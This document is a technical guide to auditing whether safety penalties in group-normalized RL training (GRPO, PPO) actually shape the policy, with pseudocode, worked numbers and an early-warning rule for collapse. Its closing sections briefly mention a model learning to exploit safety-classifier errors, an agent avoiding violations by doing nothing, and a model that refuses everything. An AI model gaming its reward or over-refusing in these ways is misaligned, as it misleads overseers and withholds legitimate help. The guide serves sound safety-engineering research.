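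Both libraries also log `frac_reward_zero_std`, the share of samples whose group has no variation in total reward. A copy of Hugging Face's trainer code in NVlabs' *DLER GDPO* sums the weighted rewards before checking for zero standard deviation, so the metric doesn't detect a penalty that is uniform across a group if the task reward varies.

The logged loss is even less informative. *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a forum post, describes a run in which the loss stayed at zero while the reward and the gradient norm did not. According to Swift, this is normal. Advantages in a group sum to zero, and on fresh samples every probability ratio is 1, so the positive and negative terms of the loss cancel. Their gradients generally don't, because each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different response's log-probability.

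In RLinf, another training library, *Training Metrics* lists the largest, smallest and mean advantage in each batch. The mean is always close to zero under group centring. The maximum is more useful, because dividing by the standard deviation of $n$ values can't produce an advantage above $\sqrt{n-1}$. If a trainer that is supposed to normalize over groups of four logs an advantage of 7, it is normalizing over at least 50 values.

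### Step 1: feed made-up rewards to the advantage code

The first test doesn't require a model. The developer passes a small table of rewards to the trainer's own advantage function, adds one penalty at a time, and checks how the advantages change.

```
R = [[1,1,0,0], [1,1,0,0]]           # two prompts, four responses each
charges = {
  "constant":        [[5,5,5,5], [5,5,5,5]],
  "per prompt":      [[5,5,5,5], [0,0,0,0]],
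  "group-shared":    [[1,1,1,1], [0,0,0,0]],
  "violation only":  [[0.5,0,0,0], [0,0,0,0]],
}
base = advantages(R)
for name, charge in charges:
    print(name, max(abs(advantages(R - charge) - base)))
```

The largest change in any advantage should match one of these columns:

| Charge | Subtract group mean | Also divide by group deviation | Whiten over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
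| Per prompt | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Group-shared | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Violation only | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The test needs at least two prompts, because with only one, batch whitening can't be told apart from group normalization.

A second input shows whether the penalty weight affects the advantage when task rewards tie. The developer sets all four task rewards to 1, penalizes the first response, and compares $\lambda = 0.5$ with $\lambda = 0.05$. If the code only subtracts the group mean, the first response's advantage shrinks from −0.375 to −0.0375. If it also divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantage is −1.73 at both weights, or about −1.5 in the code that NVlabs reproduces, which uses the sample standard deviation.

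The test should also include inputs for the other cases the reward function handles, such as a missing classifier score, a penalty above the cap or an unsafe response to a failed task. These inputs should go through the complete reward function, because subtracting a penalty by hand would skip the floor or gate under test.

A penalty can pass this test and still have the wrong weight. In groups of four, for example, similarity penalties change the advantages but keep only a third of their proper weight. The test misses this because it holds the responses fixed.

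### Step 2: log the penalty's variation within groups

During training, the developer can log two numbers for the safety term alone:

```
for each group g:
    dev[g] = std(lam * C[g])
log("safety_dev",   mean(dev))
log("safety_mixed", share of groups with dev > tolerance)
```

The tolerance should exceed the classifier's noise, so that tiny differences in score don't count as variation.

Researchers already track the same quantity for the total reward. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines, for any reward function, the share of prompts whose reward varies within the group, and plots it during training as the "effective gradient ratio". verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers diffusion models, lists the share of groups with zero deviation and the average deviation. It treats a zero-deviation share that stays above one half as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen task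 difficulty, and notes that the average deviation usually starts to fall before that share jumps.

To interpret how often a safety penalty varies within groups, you also need the violation rate. When the penalty varies in hardly any groups and violations are near zero, training has probably worked. If violations are common instead, the model is violating on some prompts nearly every time, and the penalty gives no gradient to correct it on those prompts.

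Developers can often compute these numbers after a run has finished. With `log_completions` on, Swift saves the training step, prompt, completion and each reward, so developers can recover the groups by matching rows on step and prompt. Batch averages aren't enough. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* notes that its trainer could have monitored how much of the spread came from the prediction bonus and how much from a penalty for invalid actions, but the runs logged only each term's batch mean.

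### Step 3: recompute the advantages without the penalty

A penalty may vary within groups and still be too weak to matter. The counterfactual advantage is what each response would have received if the safety term had been missing from the reward:

```
A_full = advantages(R - lam * C)
A_off  = advantages(R)
delta  = A_full - A_off
log("relative_size",   rms(delta) / rms(A_full))
log("violator_push",   mean(delta where C > 0))
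log("still_rewarded",  share of responses with C > 0 where A_full > 0)
```

Here `rms` is the root mean square. The second number should be negative. The third is the share of violating responses whose own term in the update still makes them more likely.

When the trainer divides by a standard deviation, removing the penalty also changes the divisor. In the running example, the penalty contributes −0.90 to the violator's advantage, but removing it raises that advantage by 0.70, from +0.30 to +1. A developer comparing weights within the existing update should use the −0.90, but one deciding whether to keep the penalty should use the 0.70, because that is the effect of removing it.

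The nearest published precedent is *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which plots each term's effective weight beside its learned multiplier. Plotting only the multipliers would have hidden two effects in the gridworld runs that summed rewards first. The learned multipliers for lava and battery stayed small, but their effective weights were larger and much noisier. At one point, lava's effective weight also became larger than the goal's, so the penalty for lava outweighed the reward for finishing.

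This test gives misleading results with a critic. If a PPO critic has learned to predict a constant penalty of 5 on certain prompts, removing the penalty from the reward but not from the prediction raises every advantage on those prompts by 5. A penalty that has no effect on the update then appears to have a large one. A critic with a separate output for each reward term avoids the problem, because the developer can remove the penalty and its prediction together.

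Batch whitening causes a similar false alarm, because a per-prompt penalty changes the advantages there but adds only noise. Detecting that takes gradients.

### Step 4: compare gradients against a noise level

The fourth test computes the gradient on one batch with the penalty and again without it. The difference between them always contains some sampling noise, so the developer also needs to know how large a difference noise alone would produce. Splitting the prompts at random into two halves gives an estimate:

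```
for h in (1, 2):                     # random halves of the prompts
    d[h] = grad(A_full, half=h) - grad(A_off, half=h)
size  = norm(d[1] + d[2]) / 2
noise = norm(d[1] - d[2]) / 2
```

The advantages should come from the whole batch before the split, and all responses to a prompt must stay in the same half. If the penalty pushes the weights in a consistent direction, the halves agree and `size` is well above `noise`. If the penalty adds only noise, the two numbers are about equal.

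The two-outcome example shows why the size of the difference isn't enough. With a violation rate of 20%, no baseline and a batch of 1,000 responses, a constant penalty of 10 typically moves the violation logit's gradient by about 0.13 in either direction. A working penalty of weight 1 moves it by a similar amount, 0.16. But the noise level is 0.13 for the constant penalty and 0.01 for the working one.

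On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is proportional to the advantages, so the developer can pass `delta` to the trainer in place of the advantages and get the difference from a single backward pass per half. The KL and entropy terms are the same in both versions at this point, so they cancel. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses the same property when it splits a group's gradient into one piece for each reward term. On later updates from the same batch, clipping can remove part of the penalty, so the developer has to compute both gradients in full. Repeating the test on the last update of a batch shows how much of the penalty clipping has removed.

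A consistent gradient can still point the wrong way. To check, the developer can take violating responses from other prompts, compute the gradient of their log-probability, and take its dot product with the difference. Gradients here point in the direction that increases reward, so a negative dot product means a small plain gradient step would make those violations less likely. AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, so the actual step may differ.

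### Step 5: run short training

The last test takes a lot of resources but measures behaviour directly. It should use prompts on which the starting model violates between about 20% and 80% of the time. At those rates, at least 83% of groups of eight responses will contain both safe and unsafe ones. On prompts with no violations, the test can't distinguish a working penalty from a useless one.

| Run | If the penalty works | If it always cancels |
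|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Gives the reference rate | Gives the reference rate |
| Penalty alone | Violations fall | No reward-driven change |
| Penalty alone, sign flipped | Violations rise | No reward-driven change |
| Penalty alone, costs shuffled within each group | No consistent change | No reward-driven change |
| Task reward with λ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 | Violations fall further as λ rises | Violation rate stays at the reference level |

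When a penalty is the only reward, flipping its sign negates every group-normalized advantage. If violations fall with both the original and the flipped penalty, the cause must lie outside the advantage, for example in a KL penalty that pulls the model back toward a safer starting point. Because the flipped run trains a model to break rules, developers should use a small model in a closed environment and delete the weights afterwards.

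Shuffling the costs within each group keeps the penalty's size and spread but breaks its link with unsafe behaviour. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports a related control for an extra loss that trained the 4-billion-parameter agent to predict its next observation. Across three runs, adding this loss raised average success on a 140-game test from 44.1% to 59.5%. Agents trained on shuffled predictions or random words scored between 67.9% and 87.1%, so the benefit came from the extra training updates rather than from learning how the environment works.

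Earlier studies have compared runs at several values of $\lambda$. For example, Wang tried three weights for the prediction bonus, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* tried nine lava weights from 0 to 1, each with and without a battery penalty. When the trainer summed the rewards before normalizing them, the battery penalty did not change how the agent responded to the lava weight. When the trainer normalized each reward separately, adding the battery penalty led the agent to step on lava more often at lava weights up to 0.5.

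If changing $\lambda$ doesn't affect the results, the penalty may have no influence, or it may supply nearly all the variation within groups, so that the division cancels its coefficient. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* faced this ambiguity because it used both a prediction bonus and a penalty for invalid actions. Changing the bonus's weight would have made no difference if either term had dominated. Wang resolved the ambiguity by removing the bonus and keeping the penalty, and those runs never collapsed. The run without the penalty in the table above serves the same purpose.

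Small evaluations can be misleading. Wang's 8-billion-parameter baseline averaged 32.8% in checks on 32 games during training and 45.0% in the 140-game test. A developer needs roughly 400 responses from each model to distinguish a 50% violation rate from a 40% one. With that many responses, the difference is nearly three times its standard error. This accounts for sampling noise but not for variation between training runs, and healthy 4-billion-parameter runs with different random seeds differed by 4 to 17 points. Wang also registered predictions before the runs finished, which made it harder to explain away failures. One prediction, that weaker models would collapse earlier, was wrong.

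The compute needed depends on the task. Each of Wang's larger runs took 18 to 24 hours on eight GPUs. In the gridworld study, five runs of one configuration took about three hours on 16 processor cores.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains with GRPO on 100 prompts, with four responses each. The reward has two safety terms: a charge of 5 on every response to prompts labelled risky, which are half the total, and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ on each violating response. One batch contains these groups:

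| Number of groups | Task rewards | Violations | Violator's advantage | Without the violation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | | |
| 12 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.30 | +1 |
| 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 15 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The standard log shows no obvious problem. The risk charge has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the violation penalty has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and total reward varies within every group. The violation rate is 20%.

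**Step 1** shows that the risk charge never changes an advantage. It also shows that when task rewards tie, the violation penalty has the same effect at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.05$.

In **Step 2**, the risk charge has a within-group deviation of zero in all 100 groups. The violation penalty varies within 20 groups, and its within-group deviation averages 0.043 across all 100, compared with the logged 0.2. If every prompt had a 20% violation rate, about 59 groups would contain both violating and non-violating responses. Violations are instead concentrated on certain prompts, with 60 of the 80 in the 15 groups where every response violates.

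In Step 3, the relative size of the violation penalty's effect is 32%, and the average change on violating responses is −0.28. But the advantages of 60 of the 80 violating responses don't change at all, and 42 of the 80 still have positive advantages. The eight groups with tied task rewards account for 78% of the total squared change.

**Step 4** assumes a model in which a single shared logit raises or lowers the chance of a violation on every prompt. Without the penalty, the average gradient on that logit is +0.030, because the violating response solves the task in the 12 mixed groups with varying task rewards. With the penalty, the gradient is −0.026, so the penalty contributes −0.056. When the data is randomly split in half, the penalty contributes −0.043 in one half and −0.068 in the other, which gives a noise level of 0.012. The penalty's contribution has the right sign and is more than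 four times the noise level.

However, the total gradient has the right sign only because of the eight tied groups. Without them, it would be +0.009 and training would encourage violations. The size of $\lambda$ also has no effect in those groups, so cutting $\lambda$ tenfold would reduce the penalty's contribution only from −0.056 to −0.036.

If the developer turns off the division by the standard deviation, the penalty's contribution becomes −0.019 and shrinks tenfold when $\lambda$ does. The total gradient is then −0.004 at $\lambda = 0.5$ but +0.013 at $\lambda = 0.05$. Since $\lambda$ now controls the strength of the penalty, the developer has to choose a value large enough to outweigh the task reward gained from violations.

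In step 5, the developer should separately report the 15 prompts whose sampled responses are all unsafe. If training removed every violation in the mixed groups and changed nothing else, the overall rate would fall only from 20% to 15%. It would fall further only if the model generalized from other prompts or was trained on safe responses from a separate source. The developer can drop the risk penalty or multiply it by a measure of compliance.

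### An early-warning rule

An audit describes the update at one moment, but the balance of reward terms shifts as the model changes. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* offers a published example of a rule for watching a run continuously. It raises an alarm once three things have happened:

- The entropy of the agent's outputs has declined, so its choices have become less varied.
- The agent predicts its next observation with at least 95% accuracy.
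- Episodes last at least 95% of the maximum number of steps.

Wang set the thresholds using four runs that had collapsed, then applied the rule unchanged to 14 others. The rule flagged all three collapses caused by the prediction bonus, 73, 53 and 13 steps before they happened. Among 11 runs that looked healthy during training, it flagged one, which later scored below the baseline average in the larger test.

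Falling entropy alone would have been a poor alarm, because in one healthy run entropy reached its lowest point just before success jumped from 28% to 59%. The full rule made only three detections, which are very few for judging its reliability. Wang didn't apply it to five later collapses, and it can't detect a different kind of collapse in the 8-billion-parameter model, where episodes didn't lengthen.

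The share of groups in which every attempt fails may be a simpler signal, since those are the groups where a small extra term determines the update. This share rose from 50–60% to 100% in one run that collapsed, but fell to about 25% in healthy runs as the agents learned.

For a safety penalty on an agent, a similar rule could combine fewer violations, lower task success and episodes that run to the step limit. Together, these would suggest that the agent has learned to avoid violations by doing nothing. No published study has validated this version of the rule, and a developer would have to set the thresholds on runs known to have failed.

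### How to read a pass or a failure

A correct penalty produces no gradient once the model has stopped producing violations, so a zero gradient isn't always a fault. To distinguish this case from cancellation, the developer can insert one known violation into an otherwise clean group and recompute the advantages. If the violating response's advantage falls, the penalty still works and will take effect if violations return.

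A nonzero gradient shows that the penalty changes the update, and the sign tests show whether it discourages what the classifier flags. If the classifier misses a type of harm or labels garbled text as safe, all five tests can pass while the model learns to exploit the error. To catch this, people have to read some of the responses whose advantages the penalty raises most.

Safer behaviour after training doesn't prove that the penalty caused it. The task reward may favour responses that happen to be safe, and comparing runs with and without the penalty tests for this. The model may also have started refusing everything, which would show up as refusals of harmless requests.
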